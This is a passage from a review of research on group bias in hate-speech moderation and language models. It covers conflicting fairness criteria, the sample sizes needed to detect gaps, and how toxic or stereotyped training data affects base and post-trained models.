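*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found large gaps in error rates between groups. The test sets contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group, so differences in the amount of hate could not explain the gaps. In ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people, although 200 were harmless. At least 185 flags were therefore wrong, a false positive rate of 92% or more, compared with 39% for the dataset as a whole. Overall, the services tended to flag too many texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate against disabled people.

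More recent language models also do better on some groups than on others. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on machine-written texts about 34 groups. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for texts about Christians but about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of texts about each group that are hateful.

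Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this difficulty by using sentences from HateCheck that differ only in the group they name. HateCheck's creators filled in 421 sentence templates for each of seven groups. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the sentences to four language models from Chinese companies. Overall, each model averaged at least 95% correct across hateful and harmless sentences.

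Two of the models, Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash, nevertheless missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. The models may have treated some hate against women as personal dislike of an individual rather than an attack on a group. Hy4 explained "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but explained the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed hate against women. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but these changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

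In contrast, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives for this group contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. A measured gap can therefore come from the mix of sentences in the test set as well as from a real difference created by the training set. But with only 96 harmless templates, each one counts for about a percentage point, so the test could easily miss a small gap.

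Some associations don't involve a group's name. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that about half of GPT-4o's false positives were comments with no offensive words. They asked three other models to imagine who might have written short harmless comments and in what situation. The imagined situations were more likely to involve topics such as politics and conspiracy when the model had wrongly flagged the comment. Adding a topic to the start of a comment also changed how often the models flagged it. These models are no longer current, but the study shows why balancing a dataset only by identity terms might leave other shortcuts in place.

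None of these tests shows what produced the errors, because the researchers did not control the training data.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

Equal treatment can mean several things, even for a single classifier. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, sets out three common criteria. For a hate speech detector, they amount to the following:

- **Demographic parity** requires the detector to flag the same share of comments in each group.
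- **Equal opportunity** requires the same recall for each group.
- **Equalized odds** requires the same recall and the same false positive rate for each group.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for every group, so it meets the last two criteria perfectly. On the skewed dataset, it produces these results:

| | Mentions group A | Other comments |
|---|---:|---:|
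| Hateful comments flagged | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 60 of 1,200 | 390 of 7,800 |
| Share of comments flagged | 35% | 6.9% |
| Precision | 91% | 29% |

The detector flags comments that mention group A five times as often as other comments, so it fails demographic parity. Nine in ten of its flags on comments that mention group A are correct, compared with fewer than three in ten on other comments.

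Forcing equal flag rates would make the errors unequal. If the detector flagged only 6.9% of the comments that mention group A, it would flag about 138 of them and catch at most 17% of the hateful ones. If it flagged 35% of the other comments, at least 2,600 flags would be wrong, because only 200 of those comments are hateful. Even a perfect detector would flag 40% of the comments that mention group A and 2.5% of the rest.

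On the even dataset, the same detector would flag 12.5% of the comments in each group, with a precision of 64%, and would meet all of these criteria. On either dataset, it would flag 1,250 comments in total, 800 of them correctly. An auditor who looked only at the overall share of hate speech and the detector's overall accuracy could not tell whether the criteria conflicted.

Some fairness criteria conflict mathematically, so a better training method can't reconcile them. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) cites proofs that criteria based on precision, recall and calibration (how well scores match the true chance of hate) are incompatible unless the groups have the same true rates of hate or the classifier is perfect. No single statistic about a dataset can therefore represent every sense of fairness.

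The choice of criterion also depends on what happens to flagged comments. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives high scores to any comment with the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the error harms people who use the word. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with the word appear sooner and everyone else's are delayed. If the website publishes all the reviewed comments together, the error may harm no author.

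### Balancing by group and label

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested what happens to several of these criteria when a developer balances the training data. The experiment used 160,000 news comments and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Surana trained one version normally. For another, he gave more weight to rare combinations of identity and label, so that toxic and harmless comments counted about equally for every identity. (A limit on the largest weights made this approximate.)

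In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a harmless comment mentioning the identity gets a lower toxicity score than a toxic comment that mentions no identity. The error gap is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between comments that mention the identity and comments that mention none.

| Identity mentioned | Ranking score, normal | Ranking score, balanced | Error gap, normal | Error gap, balanced |
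|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 78.0% | 88.4% | 19.9 | 21.7 |
| Black | 76.4% | 82.2% | 16.7 | 22.8 |
| Gay or lesbian | 80.1% | 91.7% | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Muslim | 82.3% | 91.0% | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Christian | 91.2% | 97.2% | 3.8 | 1.7 |

Balancing improved the ranking of harmless comments for every identity, including three not shown here. But it worsened the ranking of toxic comments for every identity with enough of them to measure. For instance, the chance that a toxic comment mentioning white people would score above a harmless comment mentioning no identity fell from 94.8% to 83.0%. Error gaps narrowed for some identities and widened for others.

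The balanced model also made more high-confidence mistakes. It gave 10.4% of harmless comments about white people a toxicity score above 0.9, compared with 0.5% for the normal model, even though its average score for such comments was lower. A website that automatically deleted only comments scoring above 0.9 would have deleted more of these harmless comments with the balanced model. The balanced model's scores were also less well calibrated for every identity relative to other comments.

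A developer could call the experiment a success by reporting the ranking of harmless comments, or a failure by reporting calibration. The experiment is evidence that balancing a dataset changes a model's errors, but it gives little reason to expect all of them to become more equal.

### How many comments it takes to establish a gap

Fewer than 300 of Surana's test comments mentioned white people, and only 146 mentioned Black people. In a group of 146, a difference of 6 percentage points is about nine comments. Groups this small are common in fairness tests, and chance can easily produce or hide a gap between them.

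Ethayarajh derived a cautious rule for the number of examples needed. Let δ be the observed gap in error rates, γ the smaller group's share of the test set, ρ the level of confidence, and σ² the variance of what each example contributes to the estimated gap. The number of examples, n, must satisfy

n > [2σ² + 2δ/(3γ)] × ln(2/(1 − ρ)) / δ².

Establishing a gap of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 11,903 examples if the two groups are equal in size and the variance is the highest that Ethayarajh considers (σ² = 4). WinoBias, which Ethayarajh describes as the largest dataset of its kind at the time, has 3,160 examples, which would be enough only for gaps of about 9.75 points or more. If the smaller group made up 20% of the test set, as group A does in the invented datasets, establishing a 5-point gap by the same rule would require about 74,000 examples.

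These numbers are higher than most auditors need, because they are based on far more variation than error rates usually have. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments in one group and 10% in another of equal size, σ² is about 0.3, and the rule requires fewer than 1,000 harmless comments. The usual approximate test for comparing two percentages requires about 420. With that many, the test would detect a true gap of 5 points only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about twice as many comments.

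Gaps in recall are much harder to establish, because recall is measured only on hateful texts. The usual test needs more than 500 hateful texts per group to distinguish a recall of 75% from one of 80%. In the invented corpus, if 0.5% of the pages that mention a minority are hateful, annotators would have to label over 100,000 random pages that mention it to find that many. They could label fewer if they used the detector under test to select likely pages, but the sample would then leave out many of the hateful pages that the detector misses.

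Using the same sentences for every group, as Wang and Song did, reduces how many sentences are needed because differences in wording cancel out. The result then applies to those sentences, which may be much simpler than real comments.

### Wrong labels in balanced data

Balancing the number of hateful examples does not correct wrong labels. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, used a Twitter dataset known for unequal labelling of dialects. They trained one classifier on data in which abusive labels were more common for tweets in African American English, and another on data in which each dialect had the same mix of labels.

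When trained on the original mix, the classifier wrongly called 8.9% of tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English. With the equal mix, the rates were 10.7% and 4.9%, so the gap did not shrink. A likely reason is that an equal mix leaves the annotators' mistakes in the data.

The equal mix did help when Iftimie and Zinn combined it with either of two techniques that train a model to ignore signs of dialect. The gaps fell from 4.9 and 4.5 points with the original mix of labels to 3.9 and 2.7 points with the equal mix, although part of the improvement came from more errors on white-aligned tweets.

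### Pretraining or the labelled dataset

Developers build most modern classifiers by taking a model that has already learned from a pretraining corpus and training it further on a labelled dataset, a step called fine-tuning. An unfair classifier could have picked up its associations during either pretraining or fine-tuning.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried to separate the two. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, for two tasks, identifying people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and detecting toxic comments in the Wikipedia data that Dixon and colleagues had used.

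Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the model's associations, such as how strongly it linked "she" with "nurse" or how negatively it completed sentences about gay people. After fine-tuning, they measured its errors, comparing recall for people described as "she" and "he" in the biographies and false positive rates for 50 identity terms in the comments.

They then changed one part of the process at a time. They skipped pretraining, added random noise to the model, or used a technique designed to remove gender associations from it. They also changed the labelled datasets by balancing the pronouns within each occupation or deleting comments that mentioned identity terms. The table shows the correlation between the pattern of errors after each change and the pattern for the unmodified model. A correlation of 1 means the same occupations or terms were affected to the same relative degree.

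| Change | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---:|---:|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Random noise added (two kinds) | 0.67 and 0.90 | 0.91 and 0.78 |
| Gender associations reduced in the model | 0.96 | not tested |
| Pronouns balanced in the labelled dataset | 0.94 | not tested |
| All comments with identity terms deleted | not tested | 0.93 |
| No pretraining, and all comments with identity terms deleted | not tested | 0.09 |

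Steed and colleagues also found that the size of the gaps hardly changed in most cases. The high correlation alone doesn't prove this, since the gaps could all have shrunk by half. For example, the classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she", however strongly they reduced the gender associations in the model. For toxic comments, adding noise or skipping pretraining slightly reduced the typical gap, but not the largest ones, such as the gap for "gay".

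The labelled dataset explained the errors better than the pretrained model's associations did. In the toxicity task, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher when the toxic share of comments with an identity term was 10 percentage points higher. It was only 3.7% higher when the model's negative associations with the term were much stronger. For occupations, nearly all of the gap between "she" and "he" followed the proportion of each pronoun in the labelled biographies.

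Balancing the labelled dataset made little difference. Steed and colleagues suggest that simple counts are only a rough indication of what a model learns from a dataset. Removing some biographies of male surgeons, for example, does not change the wording of the rest. The model also has associations from pretraining, and their toxicity classifier rated the single word "gay" as toxic. Deleting every comment with identity terms removed the old pattern only when the model had no pretraining.

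Dixon and colleagues had more success with the same Wikipedia comments, perhaps because their classifier was not built on a pretrained language model. They also added harmless uses of the terms instead of deleting comments, which gave the classifier new examples to learn from. Surana's results show that balancing can also change a pretrained model's errors, but not always for the better. These experiments suggest that developers should look for unfairness in the labelled dataset first, but that matching its percentages across groups does not reliably fix the problem. The experiments all used small models, so their results may not apply to large language models that label text from written instructions.

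### Associations inside a model and errors in its task

Other researchers have tested whether a pretrained model's associations predict how unfairly it will perform a task. These studies measure models rather than corpora, so they can't show directly whether the share of hateful text in a corpus predicts anything. But a corpus statistic is one step further from the task than a measurement of the model.

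Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared two kinds of fairness measure across 19 language models. The first kind measures associations, such as how closely a model links different groups with unpleasant words, and the second measures unequal results in tasks, including false positives in toxicity detection and the tone of generated text. For the two toxicity detection tests, correlations between the two kinds of measure ranged from −0.38 to 0.73, depending on the test and on whether it concerned gender, race or religion.

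The measures agreed better when they concerned the same kind of bias. Cao and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one association test with toxic and non-toxic ones. The test's correlation with racial differences in false positives on HateXplain rose from −0.05 to 0.49. Many of the improved correlations could still have been due to chance, but the result suggests that part of the disagreement comes from comparing measures of different things.

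In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found that standard methods of removing gender associations from a model's word representations could make an occupation classifier more biased. A modified method reduced the bias.

Cabello and colleagues point out that the people a text mentions are often not the people who wrote it. For 13 language models, they measured how strongly each model linked occupations with "he" or "she" and how well its guesses for missing words matched the choices of male and female volunteers. Models with strong associations did not consistently perform worse for one sex. RoBERTa's base version, for example, had one of the strongest associations on one measure but one of the smallest performance gaps between men and women. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the researchers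 reported only the direction of the correlations, not their strength.

They also give an imaginary example to show why the two can be unrelated. Everyone in a country speaks the same language, but southerners use "northern" as a negative word and northerners never use it. A developer who wants to be fair to northerners removes the word's negative association from a program that detects whether a text is positive or negative. The program works no better for northerners, who don't use the word, and works worse for southerners, because it can no longer recognise their complaints.

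## Whether corpus shares predict what a language model writes

People mostly use language models to write text rather than classify it, so bias can also appear in what a model writes, as insults or stereotypes. Experiments largely support the expectation that a model trained on more toxic text will write more of it, if the model has only been pretrained. The finished product can behave quite differently.

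Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a corpus produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user enters. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, where it learns to favour the better of two answers. A statistic about the pretraining corpus might therefore predict the base model's behaviour but not the assistant's.

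### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by today's standards. Every model learned from the same amount of fairly clean web text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, raising its share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each step, with different random seeds, to reduce the influence of chance.

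The models responded to 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and toxic texts about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective scored their responses from 0 to 100.

| Share of 4chan in the corpus | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | not listed | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
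| 15% | not listed | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | not listed | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The base models became more toxic as the 4chan share of their training data rose from 0% to 20%. Supervised fine-tuning almost removed the differences between them, and preference training reversed their order. The model with 10% 4chan data ended up 22 points less toxic than its base version, while the clean model ended up only 2.5 points less toxic. Ranking these two corpora by their toxic share would have correctly predicted which base model was more toxic, but not which model was more toxic after preference training.

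After preference training, the benefit was largest at 15%, where the score was lowest. At 20% the score was higher, but still well below the clean model's.

Simpler methods gave similar results. When the researchers told the models to avoid toxic content, the model trained on data that was 10% 4chan scored 29.1 and the clean one 32.1. The gap was larger with steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the signals away from it while the model writes. Weak steering lowered the scores to 16.3 for the 4chan model and 36.3 for the clean one. Strong steering lowered them to 2.6 and 19.8, but it also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model.

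### Why toxic text might make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see enough toxic text to form a distinct idea of toxicity. Neural networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in a space of internal signals. A network with more concepts than dimensions can't keep all the directions at right angles, so some overlap, and pushing against one concept then disturbs others. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

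entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions, each of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction of its own, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another concept.

The researchers first trained a toy network to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as those patterns became more common. In the billion-parameter models, the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could tell toxic from harmless text using the signals from each part of the network. Its average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the clean model, and for a few parts it was noticeably higher.

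This fits the explanation, but a one-point difference is small, and the researchers didn't show that it caused the large drop in toxicity after preference training.

### How far the 4chan result carries

The models were small and scored only 31% to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Larger models are trained on far more text and may learn a clear representation of toxicity even when it makes up a much smaller share of the training data.

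The shares were also very large. Even the smallest step, 5%, is more than the 4.1% that Mendu and colleagues found for all five kinds of toxic content in Common Crawl. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on whether a corpus with 0.5% hate speech produces a different model from one with 0.2%.

4chan is also an imperfect stand-in for toxicity. Its posts differ from web pages in slang, subject and back-and-forth style, and some are harmless. C4 also contains some toxic text. The experiment did not test adding the same amount of text from a politer forum, which would have helped to separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of forum talk.

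Finally, the models with more 4chan data were trained on more text overall. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, an increase of 28%. Replacing clean text with toxic text would have mixed the effect of more toxicity with the effect of less clean text. They compared general knowledge after equal amounts of training and found little difference, but they didn't report the same check for toxicity after preference training. The extra text could explain some of the 11-point gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

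### Removing toxic text instead

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents above a chosen Perspective score.

| Perspective threshold | Documents counted as toxic and removed | Change in average question-answering score |
|---:|---:|---:|
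| 0.95 | 2% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 14% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 24% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 39% | −2.7 |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, which agrees with the 4chan result for base models. They were also the worst at recognising toxicity after fine-tuning for that task. Models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best at it. The ordinary filter also made models worse at question answering, although the researchers point out that this may be because the models had less text to learn from.

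The toxic share is worse at predicting the effects of other changes to the corpus. Longpre and colleagues also tried a quality filter modelled on Wikipedia and books. Documents that the filter rated low were about as toxic as those it rated high, so removing them should have left the toxic share much the same. But models trained on the filtered corpus wrote more toxic text.

In other experiments, the researchers removed one source at a time from The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, and trained a new model each time. They combined several tests into one score for toxic writing and several others into a second score for recognising toxicity.

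| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Change in toxic writing | Change in recognising toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 |

Removing books had the largest effect, which makes sense because they were the most toxic source by Perspective's scores. But removing Common Crawl, which was four times as large, had only a third of the effect. The result for Wikipedia is even harder to explain. Wikipedia was 2.1% of the corpus, so even if it contained no toxic text, removing it could raise the toxic share of the rest only from, say, 4% to 4.09%. Yet the model's score on harmless prompts rose from 45.4 to 49.4. Perhaps a model learns from Wikipedia to write calmly about subjects that people elsewhere get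 angry about, an effect that the toxic share of a corpus wouldn't measure.

These figures should be read with some caution because the researchers trained each model only once. On one of the tests behind the result for books, the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with a margin of 0.7 or 0.8 either way. The researchers also used Perspective to score both the corpus and the models' writing. If Perspective misses polite hate speech, for example, a filter based on it would leave that text in the corpus, and the test would miss it in the output.

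### The same toxic text with a different training method

What a model learns from toxic text also depends on the training objective. In normal pretraining, models are trained to predict every token, including slurs. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson et al., 2025) presents a method that gives a model toxic text as input without training it to generate that text.

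The researchers took a nearly finished model with one billion parameters and repeated the last part of its pretraining, about 4 billion tokens. They replaced some of the documents with toxic ones from Reddit, so that these made up about 5% of the text. A classifier then sorted the Reddit sentences by how likely they were to be toxic. The sentences it rated almost certainly toxic contained only 34 million tokens, less than 1% of the 4 billion.

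A model normally receives a penalty of −log(p) for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Wang and colleagues tried two other penalties for toxic tokens:

- **Masking** sets the penalty to zero. The model still reads the toxic words and uses them to predict the harmless words that follow.
- **Unlikelihood training** uses −log(1 − p), which punishes the model for expecting the toxic word. If the model gives a slur a probability of 0.9, the normal penalty is only 0.1, but this one is 2.3.

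The Reddit text made the model's writing significantly more toxic with normal training but not with either of the other methods, although masking used the same kind and amount of documents. Models trained with either of those methods also had internal signals that separated toxic from harmless comments better than the normally trained model's did. These advantages remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

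Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not help the model recognise toxicity, so the toxic sentences must have helped. This agrees with the 4chan experiment and the filtering experiments. However, unlikelihood training made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

Two models can therefore train on data with the same share of toxic text and write very different things. The comparison covers only the last part of pretraining, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer masked toxic words from the beginning.

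### Toxic sentences and stereotypes

A model might also learn stereotypes from toxic text in its corpus and reproduce them in polite language. The BabyLM experiments by Trhlik and colleagues gave mixed evidence, since deleting toxic sentences lowered stereotype scores far more than rewriting them did.

Their comparison of existing models is another reason to doubt that the toxic share determines how stereotyped a model is. The best BabyLM models had about the same stereotype scores as BERT, even though they were trained on a more toxic corpus. The models also differ in design and training time, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of toxicity.

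Models that did better on tests of grammar and general knowledge also tended to have higher stereotype scores, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLM models and 0.75 among 16 standard models. A model trained on a dirtier corpus could therefore look less biased because it had learned less. Lost ability doesn't explain the effect of deleting toxic sentences, though, because deleting the same number of harmless sentences weakened the model about as much.

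Trhlik and colleagues also lowered the stereotype scores without removing any toxic text. For each sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, such as "she is a doctor" for "he is a doctor". This enlarged the corpus by about 59% and copied toxic sentences along with harmless ones. The scores still fell clearly, and by more than when they duplicated the same number of random sentences. For gender stereotypes at least, it seems to matter which words occur together, whether or not the sentences are toxic.

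These models fill in missing words and don't write whole texts, so the tests measured which sentences the models scored as more likely. The models also had no post-training.

### Men and women in captioned images

The largest test of whether associations in a dataset carry over to models uses captioned images, not text alone. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find the people in LAION-400M and label each one's apparent gender and ethnicity. They excluded people who were too small in the image to judge, which left nearly 200 million. The software labeled about 42% of these as male and 35% as female. The rest had no clear gender label or overlapped in the image with someone of the other gender.

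The labels let researchers measure associations that a count of hateful captions would miss. Among images whose captions contained words about crime, for example, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset.

To test the effect on models, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images that had it in the caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured the same association in two kinds of model:

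- For CLIP, which scores how well images and text match, they tested whether the word matched pictures of women better than pictures of men.
- For Stable Diffusion, which generates images, they asked for 100 pictures of each kind of person and counted how many showed a woman.

The shares in the dataset predicted the models' associations well. For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers tested it with. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.80. Both were trained on parts of a later, larger LAION dataset, which the researchers assumed was similar to LAION-400M.

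Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the dataset predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias. This percentage is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation between words that a straight line can explain. It is not the share of the bias that the data caused. Suppose women appear in 20% of the images captioned "engineer", 50% of those captioned "student" and 80% of those captioned "nurse", and a model shows women in 10%, 40% and 70% of its pictures. The dataset would predict 100% of the variation, even though the model's share of women was 10 percentage points too low for every word.

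Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations, which the researchers left for later work. If "captain" often appears near "ship", and "ship" appears mostly with men, a model might link captains with men through "ship". Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who didn't look white. They didn't train any models on altered data, so the strong correlation doesn't prove that changing the captions would change the models by the same amount.

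### Men and women in a model's stories

For text, the closest equivalent is the study of occupations in Dolma by Thaler and colleagues. They compared the corpus with what three versions of the language model OLMo 7B wrote about the same occupations: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with preference training as well. They used 23 prompts, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and collected over three million responses. They counted a response as male or female only if all its gendered words were of one gender.

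An occupation's score for one-sidedness was the distance of its female share from 50%. "Homemaker", at 84.8% female in the corpus, scored 0.348, and an occupation with 15.2% female words would score the same.

| Occupations | Corpus | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
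| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model followed the corpus closely. Occupations with few women in the corpus also had few in the model's writing, whichever prompts and settings the researchers used. Overall, women appeared even less often in the model's writing than in the corpus.

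The counting method could cause part of that exaggeration. Suppose a response has three gendered words and each is male with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. The response will be entirely male 34.3% of the time and entirely female 2.7% of the time. If the researchers discard the mixed responses, 93% of those left will be male. Gendered words in a real response usually refer to the same person, so the distortion would be smaller but in the same direction.

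After post-training, the corpus was a much poorer guide to what the model wrote. The average for the version with preference training was 0.25, the same as for the corpus, but the corpus leaned towards men and the model leaned towards women in most occupations. Comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that the model had reproduced the corpus.

The shares in the post-training data wouldn't have predicted this either. In the examples for supervised fine-tuning, 61% of the gendered associations were male. The answers used for preference training also leaned towards men, though less in the preferred answers (an imbalance of 12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned to move away from the more stereotyped rejected answers. If so, the difference between the two sets of answers mattered more than the share of men in either.

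The stereotypes remained but were weaker. The fine-tuned models wrote about women more often in almost every occupation, but less so in jobs traditionally done by men. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports the same pattern in models given an invented person's job and education but not their gender. Post-training made the models more likely to write about a woman across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes about particular jobs persisted.

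One weakness of the Dolma study is that the base model had to finish incomplete sentences, while the fine-tuned versions answered questions. Some of the apparent effect of post-training might come from that difference. Wording seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because varying the prompts within each version changed the results very little.

### Word pairs from the start of training to the end

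Yahia and colleagues measured how the link between corpus and model develops over time, using sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A bias score of 50% means a model has no overall preference for the stereotyped versions.

For each pair, they calculated how strongly the corpus associated the group with each description. The measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words u and v occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

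PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

If "Italy" and "lazy" occurred within 40 words of each other twice as often as expected by chance, their PMI would be 1. If "Italy" and "diligent" did so four times as often as expected by chance, their PMI would be 2. The difference, 1 − 2 = −1, would predict that a model is more likely to pair "Italy" with "diligent" than with "lazy".

At the start of pretraining, these differences were unrelated to the models' preferences. A positive correlation appeared by step 2,000 in both model families tested, and it remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, at about the time the model was learning to produce fluent language. Both the score and its link with the corpus then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training.

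To see what post-training had done inside the models, the researchers used a technique called activation patching:

1. They added random noise to the model's representation of the group's name, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference for the stereotype.
2. They put back one of the original internal signals and measured how much of the preference returned.
3. They repeated this with a signal from the other version of the same model, so that a base model received signals from its post-trained version and the other way round.

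In three model families, signals from a model's other version (before or after post-training) restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own signals. Post-training apparently left the internal basis of the stereotypes in place. It changed their strength only modestly, and not always in the same direction. For professions, the preference grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

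Changing the corpus mix had less predictable effects. The researchers compared models trained on Dolma, on another corpus called DCLM-Baseline, and on mixtures of the two.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | Bias score on StereoSet |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 61.9% |

The mixture with 75% scored higher than either corpus alone, so averaging the two corpora's results would not have predicted its score. But each figure comes from a single model. Across ten smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, scores on this test had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. Most of the differences in the table are about that size, so chance could easily account for them. Chance could also easily account for some of the effects of removing a single source, such as Reddit.

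Chance matters even more for narrower categories. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance, which was based on 72 sentence pairs, varied by 19 points across the ten seeds, while the overall score on the same test varied by 4.

### Which statistic predicts which behaviour

The results so far suggest that a corpus statistic is most likely to predict what a language model writes when the statistic measures the same thing as the test of the model, and when the model hasn't had post-training.

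| Statistic about the corpus | Behaviour | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic text | Toxic writing | Usually rises with the share, with exceptions for some sources and filters | Nearly level after supervised fine-tuning and reversed after preference training, in one experiment |
| Share of toxic sentences | Preference for stereotypes | Falls if the sentences are deleted, but barely if they are rewritten | Not tested |
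| Share of women by occupation | Gender of the people a model writes about | Closely related | Weakly related, though stereotypes about jobs remain |
| Association between pairs of words | Preference for stereotypes | Positively related | Still positively related |

Thaler and colleagues found that post-training caused a large shift towards women, while Yahia and colleagues found that it hardly changed stereotyped preferences. The results most likely differ because Thaler's team counted pronouns in finished answers, while Yahia's team compared the probabilities of ready-made sentences. An assistant may have learned to write "she" about engineers and still assign a higher probability to a sentence about a male engineer. The teams also used different models, so settling the question would require running both tests on the same ones.

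A similar split seems to exist in habits unrelated to social groups. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that favourite answers that stay the same when the question is reworded mostly date from pretraining, while those that depend on the wording become more numerous during post-training.

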